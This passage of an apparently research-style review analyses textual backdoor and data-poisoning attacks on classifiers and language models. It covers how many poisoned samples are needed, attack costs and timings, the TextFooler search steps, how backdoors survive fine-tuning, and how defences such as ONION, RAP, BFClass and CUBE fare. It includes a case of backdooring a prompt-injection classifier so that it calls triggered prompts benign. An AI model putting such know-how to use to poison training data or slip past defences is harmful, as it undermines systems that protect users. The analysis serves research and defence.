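Every attack did best, or tied for best, on AG News, where a 1% poisoning rate means about 15 times as many poisoned samples as on the other datasets. This is consistent with the number of poisoned samples affecting success. However, the datasets also differ in subject and text length, and the sentence-structure attack did far better on HSOL than on SST-2, even though HSOL had slightly fewer poisoned samples.

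Kirci and Gursoy's results also show that the number of poisoned examples can't be the only factor. Their style attack almost always succeeded with about 225 poisoned IMDB reviews, but succeeded only about 60% of the time with 770 poisoned forum posts. An IMDB review is about 13 times as long as a post, so each review probably contains much more evidence of the style.

### Experiments that vary the clean data

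A better test is to keep the poisoned samples the same and change the amount of clean data. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) did this in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. They trained large language models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch and planted a backdoor that made them produce gibberish after a trigger. The largest models trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest.

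The attack worked about equally well on every size of model with 250 poisoned documents, and failed on all of them with 100. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the smallest model's training text and 0.00016% of the largest model's.

Souly and colleagues found the same pattern in fine-tuning, which is closer to how developers build text classifiers. They trained Llama 3.1 8B to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger was present, and varied the amount of harmless training data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples. The attack's success depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples. These were generative models, so the result may not hold for a classifier such as BERT.

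In *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors*, Lelle (2026) studied a language model fine-tuned to classify prompts as harmless or as injections, which are attempts to smuggle instructions into an AI system. Lelle added between 0 and 50 poisoned samples to 546 clean ones. Each poisoned sample contained a fixed trigger phrase and had its label changed to "benign".

| Poisoned samples | Attack success rate |
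|---|---|
| 10 | 1.7% |
| 15 | 31.1% |
| 20 | 72.8% |
| 24 | 93.9% |
| 25 | 100% |

Ten poisoned samples had no effect, but 25 made the backdoor completely reliable. This threshold varies between models. With a larger version of the same model, which has 7 billion parameters instead of 1.5 billion, five samples gave a success rate of 58% and 15 were enough for a reliable backdoor.

Lelle kept the number of clean samples fixed, so the number of poisoned samples and the poisoning rate rose together, and the experiment can't separate their effects. Which one matters would also depend on the training schedule. Lelle limited training to 200 updates with 16 examples each, so the model processed each example between five and six times. With ten times as much clean data and the same limit, the model would process poisoned examples only about 15 times instead of about 140, so the same number of poisoned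 samples would probably not be enough. If the victim instead trained for a fixed number of passes through the data, the model would process each poisoned sample as often as before.

### When clean data strengthens the backdoor

More clean data can even help the attacker. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) trained a small classifier of handwritten digits on 500 poisoned images of the digits 0 to 4, each with a white patch in the corner and labelled as 7. The training data also contained correctly labelled images of 5, 6, 8 and 9. When the researchers added the patch to new images of those four digits, the classifier labelled only 9.8% of them as 7. This rose to 60.5% after they added 9,000 clean images of the digits 0 to 4 to the training set.

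Without the clean images, every 0 to 4 in the training data had both a patch and the label 7, so the classifier could learn to label these digits 7 even without the patch. Adding clean images of the same digits with their correct labels made the patch the best predictor of the wrong label.

Most text classifiers would probably not show such a large effect, because their training sets already contain thousands of clean texts from every class. Clarke and colleagues also found that the attack needed a minimum number of poisoned examples. In an experiment with a language model, training on 600 poisoned examples among 20,000 clean ones led the model to show the trained-in behaviour in 77.3% of responses to the trigger. With 100 poisoned examples and the same total, it did so in 7.7%.

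### Rare and common triggers

One reason the evidence is mixed may be that some triggers also occur in clean texts. The z-score from BITE gives a rough way to estimate the effect. Suppose half the training texts have the target label, k poisoned samples contain a trigger word, and the word also appears in m clean texts, evenly divided between the labels. The formula then simplifies to

z = k / √(k + m)

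If the word never appears in clean texts, m is zero and z is √k, so z depends only on k and not on the size of the training set. If the word is common, m grows with the training set and weakens the link.

Suppose a word appears in 1% of clean texts and the attacker adds it to 69 samples in a training set the size of SST-2. Its z-score is about 5.9. In a training set ten times larger, the same 69 samples give a z-score of only 2.5. The attacker would need about 173 samples to get back to 5.9, far fewer than the 690 needed to keep the poisoning rate constant. The z-score measures only a statistical link, so a real classifier may behave differently.

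A mathematical result for simpler models shows the same dependence. Peinemann, Arnold and colleagues (2025), in *Provable one-poison backdoor attacks on linear models and ReLU neural networks*, proved that a single poisoned sample can be enough if the attacker can make it strong enough. A linear classifier represents each input as a list of numbers, and strength here means the size of the numbers in the poisoned sample. For one common way of training such a classifier, the strength must exceed

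½ × (nτR + √(n²τ²R² + 4/C))

In this formula, n is the number of training samples, R is the maximum size of a clean input, and C is a training setting. τ is an upper limit on how closely any clean input aligns with the trigger's direction. If clean inputs barely align with the trigger, τ is close to zero and the required strength is about 1/√C, whatever the size of the training set. Otherwise, the required strength eventually grows in proportion to n.

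The proof supports the idea that a rare word or phrase needs a fairly constant number of poisoned samples, while the ordinary words BITE uses may need more in a larger dataset. It doesn't mean that one poisoned review is enough, because a text attacker can't make one sentence 1,000 times stronger.

Preparation time could depend heavily on whether the attack needs a fixed number of poisoned samples or a fixed percentage of the training set. If 69 samples were enough for the style attack in a training set of 700,000 short sentences, rewriting them would still take about a minute. At a 1% rate, the attacker would have to rewrite 7,000 sentences, which would take about an hour and a half. Selecting samples with a surrogate would add about the same time in either case.

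## What the timings say about practical feasibility

For texts of about 20 words, even the slower attacks take only one to three seconds per input. Whether that hinders an attacker depends on latency, the time it takes to produce one altered text, and throughput, the number of texts the attacker can alter in an hour.

Dividing the texts among several graphics cards raises throughput but does little to reduce latency. BITE runs its language model up to seven times on a 19-word sentence, and each run depends on the result of the previous one, so a second card wouldn't finish that sentence any sooner. Processing texts in batches can even increase latency, because the first text has to wait for the rest of its batch.

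### One email, a campaign and a conversation

An attacker with a single phishing email or review will barely notice the time it takes to process. Even the sentence-structure attack took only 77 seconds on an average IMDB review. Before that, the attacker has a longer wait while the victim collects the poisoned samples, trains a classifier and deploys it. This could take months, and the attacker can't speed it up.

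Throughput matters more for a bulk campaign. At 1.38 seconds per sentence, BITE can alter about 63,000 short sentences a day on one card, and a million would take 16 days. Long texts are a bigger problem for some methods. At the speeds that Li and colleagues measured for BGMAttack and its rivals, altering 10,000 IMDB reviews one at a time would take nearly nine days with the sentence-structure attack, a day and a half with ChatGPT and 80 minutes with mBART. Finishing the slowest job in an hour would take more than 200 machines.

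Among these cases, latency matters much only in a live exchange, such as a chat with a moderation filter. A person typing 40 words a minute takes nearly 30 seconds to write a 19-word message, so an extra second or two would hardly stand out, but a 77-second delay would.

Delays could also matter when programs react to each other within fractions of a second. Gupta and colleagues mention classifiers that predict share prices from news as a possible target. An attacker who writes a false story in advance can also add the trigger in advance, so the delay matters only if the text has to respond to something that has just happened. Using a fixed word as the trigger avoids the delay even then.

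### What an hour of computing costs

The two stages of BITE's SST-2 experiment together took 33 minutes, which would cost 55 cents on a graphics card rented at $1 an hour, or $1.65 at $3 an hour.

For each dollar of hourly rent, an additional sentence costs about 0.04 cents, or $383 per million sentences. Having GPT-3.5 rewrite a million sentences cost almost the same in 2023. Renting several cards at once doesn't change the total, because ten cards for one hour cost as much as one card for ten hours.

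The cost is therefore too small to deter anyone with a few thousand short texts. It could matter to a spammer who sends millions of messages and earns very little from each, but that spammer could use a fixed trigger word for almost nothing, as long as nobody reads the messages closely.

### One query against a search

An attacker can also leave the classifier unpoisoned and search for an adversarial example for each text, which requires no preparation. Gupta and colleagues argue that this search takes a lot of computation and may require many queries to the victim's model, while a backdoor requires one.

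Published query counts support the second part of this argument. TextFooler, an attack that Jin, Jin and colleagues (2019) describe in *Is BERT Really Robust?*, works in two stages:

1. The program deletes each word in turn and asks the victim's model how confident it now is in the correct label. The words whose removal matters most go to the top of a list.
2. Starting with the top word, the program collects up to 50 synonyms and discards those that don't fit the grammar or change the meaning too much. It submits a version of the text with each remaining synonym, keeps the best one and moves on to the next word until the label changes.

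For a 20-word film-review sentence, the first stage needs about 21 queries, including one for the original text. The average total against BERT was 166, so most queries tested synonyms.

Li, Ma and colleagues (2020) reduced the number of queries in *BERT-ATTACK* by having a copy of BERT suggest replacements that fit the context. They compared their attack with TextFooler on four kinds of text. The first row of the table comes from the TextFooler paper, which doesn't cover BERT-ATTACK.

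| Texts | Average length in words | TextFooler queries | BERT-Attack queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film-review sentences | 20 | 166 | Not measured |
| AG News | 43 | 357 | 213 |
| Yelp reviews | 157 | 743 | 273 |
| IMDB reviews | 215 | 1,134 | 454 |
| News articles, real and fake | 885 | 4,403 | 1,558 |

*Verifying the Robustness of Automatic Credibility Assessment* (2023) reports similar figures for several attacks on classifiers that detect misinformation. Good attacks needed fewer than 60 queries per text on one task with short texts and just over 100 on another. Tasks with long texts required hundreds or thousands of queries per text.

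These searches often succeed. TextFooler cut BERT's accuracy on the film-review sentences from 86.0% to 11.5%, changing BERT's label for about 87% of the sentences it had classified correctly. BITE succeeded on 62.8% of similar sentences at a 1% poisoning rate. If BITE fails, the attacker can rephrase the original text and try again, but each retry takes another query.

### Many queries need not take long

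The other part of the argument, that the search takes a lot of computation, is weaker for short texts. *BFClass* (Li, Mekala and colleagues, 2021) measured a BERT classifier's speed on a single graphics card at 160 SST-2 sentences a second. At that speed, TextFooler's 166 queries would take about one second, slightly less than BITE needs to alter a sentence.

This estimate is rough because it leaves out TextFooler's checks on grammar and meaning, and because the two attacks ran on different hardware. But it suggests that the number of queries is a poor measure of computing time when the attacker has a copy of the victim's model.

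On long texts, BITE could be slower than TextFooler or BERT-Attack. By the earlier estimate, BITE would take about three minutes on a 231-word review. At the 68 IMDB reviews a second that Li, Mekala and colleagues measured, TextFooler's 1,134 queries would take 17 seconds and BERT-Attack's 454 would take seven. Their classifier used a window of only 64 word pieces, so queries with full-length reviews would take longer, but probably still less time than BITE.

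The number of queries matters much more when the victim's model runs on somebody else's server. If each reply takes half a second, 166 queries sent one after another take 83 seconds. The queries may also cost money, and the server's operator may notice 166 nearly identical messages from the same sender.

TextFooler needs the victim model's confidence scores, which many targets don't reveal. The sender of an email, for example, usually can't see the spam filter's score. An attacker without those scores can run the search on a surrogate model and submit only the result, but such examples often fail on a different model. *Target Model Agnostic Adversarial Attacks with Query Budgets on Language Understanding Models* (2021) presents an attack designed to transfer between models. With up to four words changed to fool BERT, the attack transferred to another model, XLNet, at a rate of 28% on one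 task and 15% on another, compared with 14% and 6% for TextFooler.

These tasks involved pairs of sentences, so the rates aren't directly comparable with BITE's success on film reviews. They still suggest that the backdoor's main advantage over a search is that it can work on a model the attacker has never been able to query. But the attacker needs a way to alter the training data.

### When preparation saves time

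BITE takes 12 minutes to prepare on SST-2, so it saves time overall only if it then processes each input faster than a search such as TextFooler would. The next table estimates when this happens for 20-word sentences by comparing BITE's 1.38 seconds per input with TextFooler's 166 queries, sent one at a time.

| Time per query | TextFooler's time per input | Inputs needed for BITE to save time |
|---|---|---|
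| 6 milliseconds (local copy of the model) | 1.0 second | BITE never saves time |
| 20 milliseconds | 3.3 seconds | About 370 |
| 100 milliseconds | 17 seconds | About 50 |
| 500 milliseconds | 83 seconds | 9 |

BITE can make up its preparation time over enough inputs only if each query takes more than about 8 milliseconds. With faster queries, it falls further behind TextFooler with every input. The comparison would shift towards BITE if it included the time for TextFooler's own checks, and towards TextFooler if it counted only successful inputs.

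BITE takes an estimated three minutes per input, so for a 231-word review it could be faster than TextFooler only if each TextFooler query took more than about 160 milliseconds.

A backdoor with a fixed word compares much better. If the attacker chooses the samples at random, preparation takes less than a second and each input takes almost no time, so the attack is faster than a search from the first input. If the attacker instead spends nine minutes training a surrogate model, the backdoor would take less total time than even the one-second local search after about 520 inputs.

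### How clean training wears a backdoor down

All these calculations assume that the backdoor keeps working. If the victim later trains the model on clean data, the attack's success rate can fall while the time per input stays the same.

Li and colleagues tested this by training their backdoored BERT models on clean texts for another three epochs, or passes through the data. The table gives the attack success rates before and after.

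| Dataset | Rare words | Sentence structure | Google Translate | ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 100% → 100% | 97.6% → 82.1% | 83.8% → 46.8% | 90.2% → 56.1% |
| AG News | 100% → 100% | 99.4% → 88.6% | 95.4% → 56.7% | 98.2% → 84.7% |
| Amazon | 100% → 100% | 43.7% → 41.9% | 98.1% → 73.8% | 99.4% → 92.8% |
| Yelp | 99.9% → 99.9% | 42.6% → 39.9% | 98.6% → 79.6% | 99.5% → 96.5% |
| IMDB | 100% → 100% | 58.2% → 38.6% | 98.7% → 78.3% | 99.5% → 88.0% |

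A fixed sentence remained as effective after further training as the rare words, with success rates above 99% on every dataset. This is probably because clean texts almost never contain these triggers, so training on them does little to change the model's response to the triggers. ChatGPT's phrasing overlaps with ordinary writing, so training on clean examples can weaken the association between that phrasing and the label.

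Because of the drop, an attacker who uses ChatGPT on SST-2 has to alter about 890 sentences instead of 550 to get 500 successes, but the attack still works more than half the time.

Three epochs are little extra training for the victim, since the original training took 13. Getting the clean data is harder. A victim who had a complete clean dataset would have had little reason to train on the poisoned one.

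Backdoors triggered by fixed words don't always survive fine-tuning. Cui and colleagues studied attackers who publish a backdoored model that others then fine-tune. Three attacks (two with single-word triggers and one with a combination of words) had success rates of 100% on SST-2, but only 11% to 20% after fine-tuning on clean IMDB reviews. When the researchers planted the backdoors using IMDB and fine-tuned on SST-2, the rates stayed at 93% or higher. They conclude that training on a larger dataset can erase a backdoor planted using a smaller one.

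Fine-tuning on clean IMDB reviews doesn't remove every backdoor, though. In a similar experiment in *RAP* (2021), the attacker had trained the models on Yelp or Amazon reviews, and the word and sentence triggers still succeeded at least 96% of the time after fine-tuning.

Training a new model from scratch removes the old backdoor, but if the poisoned samples are still in the data, it plants the backdoor again with no further work by the attacker. The same samples can also affect everyone else who trains on that dataset, so the attacker does the work once for several victims.

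To remove a backdoor, the victim can use REACT, a method that You and colleagues propose. The victim adds a few texts in the trigger style with a different label and retrains the model. Retraining RoBERTa would take about 13 minutes on SST-2 and five and a half hours on AG News. But the victim first has to find out that an attack has happened and what the trigger is.

### Screening every input

The victim can also spend time either once, by cleaning the training set, or on every input, by screening each text that users submit. Screening puts the victim at a disadvantage because they have to check everyone's texts, while the attacker adds triggers only to their own.

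The screening methods differ mainly in how many times they run a model on each text:

- ONION looks for words that don't fit. The language model GPT-2 measures how surprising the text is, then repeats the measurement with each word left out. If the text becomes much less surprising without a word, ONION deletes it. A 19-word sentence takes about 20 runs of GPT-2 and one of the classifier.
- STRIP makes several altered copies of the text and checks how much the classifier's predictions vary. A strong trigger tends to keep the label the same. With N copies, this takes N + 1 predictions.
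- RAP adds a specially prepared word that lowers the classifier's confidence on ordinary texts but has little effect on triggered ones. This takes two predictions, one with the word and one without.

Li, Mekala and colleagues found that ONION took about half a second to screen each SST-2 sentence (2.1 sentences a second). *Defending against Insertion-based Textual Backdoor Attacks via Attribution* (2023) reports 0.99 seconds per sentence. The two papers differ much more on IMDB, with 20 seconds per review in the first and 1.98 in the second. Differences in batching or in how much of each review ONION processed could explain the gap.

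The second paper also presents AttDef, which uses the classifier's gradients to find the words that contribute most to its prediction. AttDef took 0.26 seconds on SST-2 and 0.47 seconds on IMDB, so its running time depends much less on text length.

Suppose a site receives a million short texts a day and 1,000 of them carry BITE's trigger. The attacker needs 23 minutes of computing to alter those 1,000. Screening all the texts with ONION at half a second each would take one card nearly six days, so the site would need six cards to keep up. RAP would take only about three and a half hours, at two predictions per text and 160 predictions a second.

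False alarms add to the burden. If a screening method wrongly flags 1% of ordinary texts, the site has to reject or check 10,000 of them a day. Checking them at six seconds each would take a person nearly 17 hours.

RAP takes little time to run, so it would be attractive if it worked reliably. In the original experiments on reviews, it missed at most 1.4% of texts with fixed triggers, at a false-alarm rate of about 1%. But when Cui and colleagues tested it on SST-2, it missed 91% of the texts with a rare-word trigger. On AG News it caught more attacks, but wrongly rejected about three quarters of the ordinary texts.

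### Cleaning the training set once

Cleaning the training data does not slow down classification afterwards. BFClass, a method from Li, Mekala and colleagues, looks for words that seem out of place and occur unusually often under one label. It then deletes the training texts in which such a word appears to be a trigger. This took 3 minutes on SST-2, 15 on Yelp and 26 on IMDB.

The victim can also calculate a break-even point from these times. On SST-2, cleaning with BFClass takes less time than screening with ONION after about 380 inputs. On IMDB, using the slower of the two ONION timings, the break-even point is about 80 inputs. A classifier in regular use would quickly exceed either number.

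The published times may leave out some of the setup time. According to the AttDef paper, a defender may have to simulate eight attacks on AG News to set BFClass's parameters, each taking three hours. AttDef needed 40 minutes to check the 110,000 training texts.

BFClass cut the success rate of single-word triggers on SST-2 from 92% to 11%, but it isn't designed for triggers that consist of a style or sentence structure. Cui and colleagues' CUBE can detect some of those. The victim trains a model on the suspect data and groups the texts by how the model represents them internally. Mislabelled poisoned samples often form a separate group, and CUBE keeps only the largest group for each label. When 10% of the SST-2 training set was poisoned, this reduced the style attack's success rate from 77% to 22%.

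Cui and colleagues don't report how long CUBE takes, but it requires one extra round of training, plus the time for grouping the texts.

DeBITE, the defence from the BITE paper that deletes words with high z-scores, is probably much faster, although no timing is available. Counting the words in 6,920 short sentences should take a few seconds at most and needs no graphics card.

### Defences against the harder attacks

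Gupta and colleagues compared six defences on SST-2 at a 5% poisoning rate, using only attacks that left the labels correct. The first three columns give attack success rates, and the last gives clean accuracy for the model poisoned by BITE.

| Defence | Style | Sentence structure | BITE | Clean accuracy (BITE) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31.5% | 49.9% | 66.2% | 91.7% |
| ONION (each input) | 35.8% | 57.0% | 60.3% | 88.4% |
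| STRIP (each input) | 30.7% | 52.4% | 62.9% | 90.5% |
| RAP (each input) | 26.7% | 47.8% | 63.2% | 87.8% |
| CUBE (once) | 31.5% | 49.9% | 66.2% | 91.7% |
| BKI (once) | 27.8% | 48.4% | 65.3% | 91.5% |
| DeBITE (once) | 27.9% | 33.9% | 56.7% | 90.8% |

(BKI removes training texts that contain words with an unusually strong influence on the model's predictions.)

More computation didn't lead to better protection. ONION runs GPT-2 about 20 times per sentence, yet it made two of the attacks more successful, perhaps because it deleted words that supported the correct label. CUBE had no effect. Gupta and colleagues suggest that poisoned samples stand out in the model's internal representations only when their labels are wrong.

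DeBITE did best against BITE and the sentence-structure attack, and probably takes the least computing time of the six defences. However, BITE still succeeded on 517 of the 912 test inputs with DeBITE, compared with 604 without a defence. Some of those 517 successes are probably mistakes that a clean model would also make, so cleaning the training data can't be expected to remove them.

The fastest defence therefore gives limited protection against attacks that use correct labels and inconspicuous triggers. The same defences do much better against attacks that use fixed words and wrong labels, which helps explain why an attacker might spend 12 minutes on BITE when a fixed word takes less than a second.

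### Getting into the training data

The timings don't include the effort of getting poisoned samples into the training set, which depends on who collects the data. An attacker who publishes a dataset on a public hub can poison as much of it as they like, but the attack depends on someone using it. An attacker who posts reviews on a site has to get each one past the site's checks, and the victim might collect only some of them. If the victim uses half the site's reviews, an attacker who needs 69 poisoned samples has to post about 138. To poison a company's private archive, an attacker might need to break in or get help from an insider.

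Even simple manual work can take longer than the computing. If posting a review takes a minute, posting 69 takes over an hour, about twice as long as the two stages of BITE combined. Cutting the number of poisoned samples from 69 to 10 would save almost an hour of posting.

BITE also becomes less effective without word counts from the whole training set. Its success rate fell from 79.1% to 63.3% on hate speech and from 47.6% to 30.9% on tweets, in addition to the drop on SST-2 described earlier. Gupta and colleagues suggest that an attacker could take the counts from a similar public dataset instead. They didn't test this, so it isn't clear how much of the lost success it would recover.

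### Would a person notice?

Gupta and colleagues also tested whether people could spot poisoned training samples. For each attack, they mixed 50 altered sentences with 150 clean ones and had five crowd workers vote on which ones a machine had edited. They measured the results with macro F1, which averages scores for the two groups and penalises both missed edits and false alarms. The workers scored 0.57 for the style attack, 0.61 for BITE and 0.71 for the sentence-structure attack. Randomly marking a quarter of the sentences as edited would score about 0.5, so the workers did slightly better than chance on the first two.

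Crowd workers may not be the best test of careful inspection. You et al. first tried them on a simpler task, judging whether SST-2 sentences were positive or negative, and they barely beat chance even on the original sentences. Graduate students did far better. A developer who knows the data well might also notice more than the workers in Gupta et al. did.

Carefully reading the whole SST-2 training set, however, would take 11.5 hours and cost about $290, at six seconds per sentence and the pay rate that You and colleagues used. Most developers would probably read only a sample. At a 1% poisoning rate, a random sample of 100 sentences has about a 37% chance of including no poisoned ones. If the whole set has only 10 poisoned sentences, that chance rises to about 87%.

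### Two ways to read a small bill

On one reading of these figures, the threat is practical because the attacks need few resources. An attacker can prepare BITE on an ordinary rented GPU in less time than a television programme lasts, and loses very little if the attempt fails. They can therefore poison many datasets in the hope that somebody trains on one of them. The tools are also easy to obtain, since the language models are public and researchers have released code for several of the attacks.

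The other reading is that the computing required was never the main obstacle. Dai and Chen's 2019 attack, which inserted a sentence, already needed almost no computing. Later attacks mostly made backdoors harder to notice, and often needed more computing. Gupta and colleagues say that many obstacles keep their attack, BITE, from causing harm in practice, including the access it requires and the narrow type of task it works on.

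A rough calculation supports the second reading when the attacker has to place samples by hand. If only one attempt in 100 reaches a classifier that the attacker can exploit, preparing BITE 100 times would take 20 hours on one card, or $20 at $1 an hour. Posting 69 reviews for each attempt, at a minute each, would take 115 hours. Making BITE ten times faster would save $18 but would not reduce the posting time.

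The first reading is stronger for public datasets, where an attacker can upload all the poisoned samples in one file. Because the attack needs little computation, the attacker can make many attempts. Whether any succeed depends on how carefully developers choose and check the data they download.
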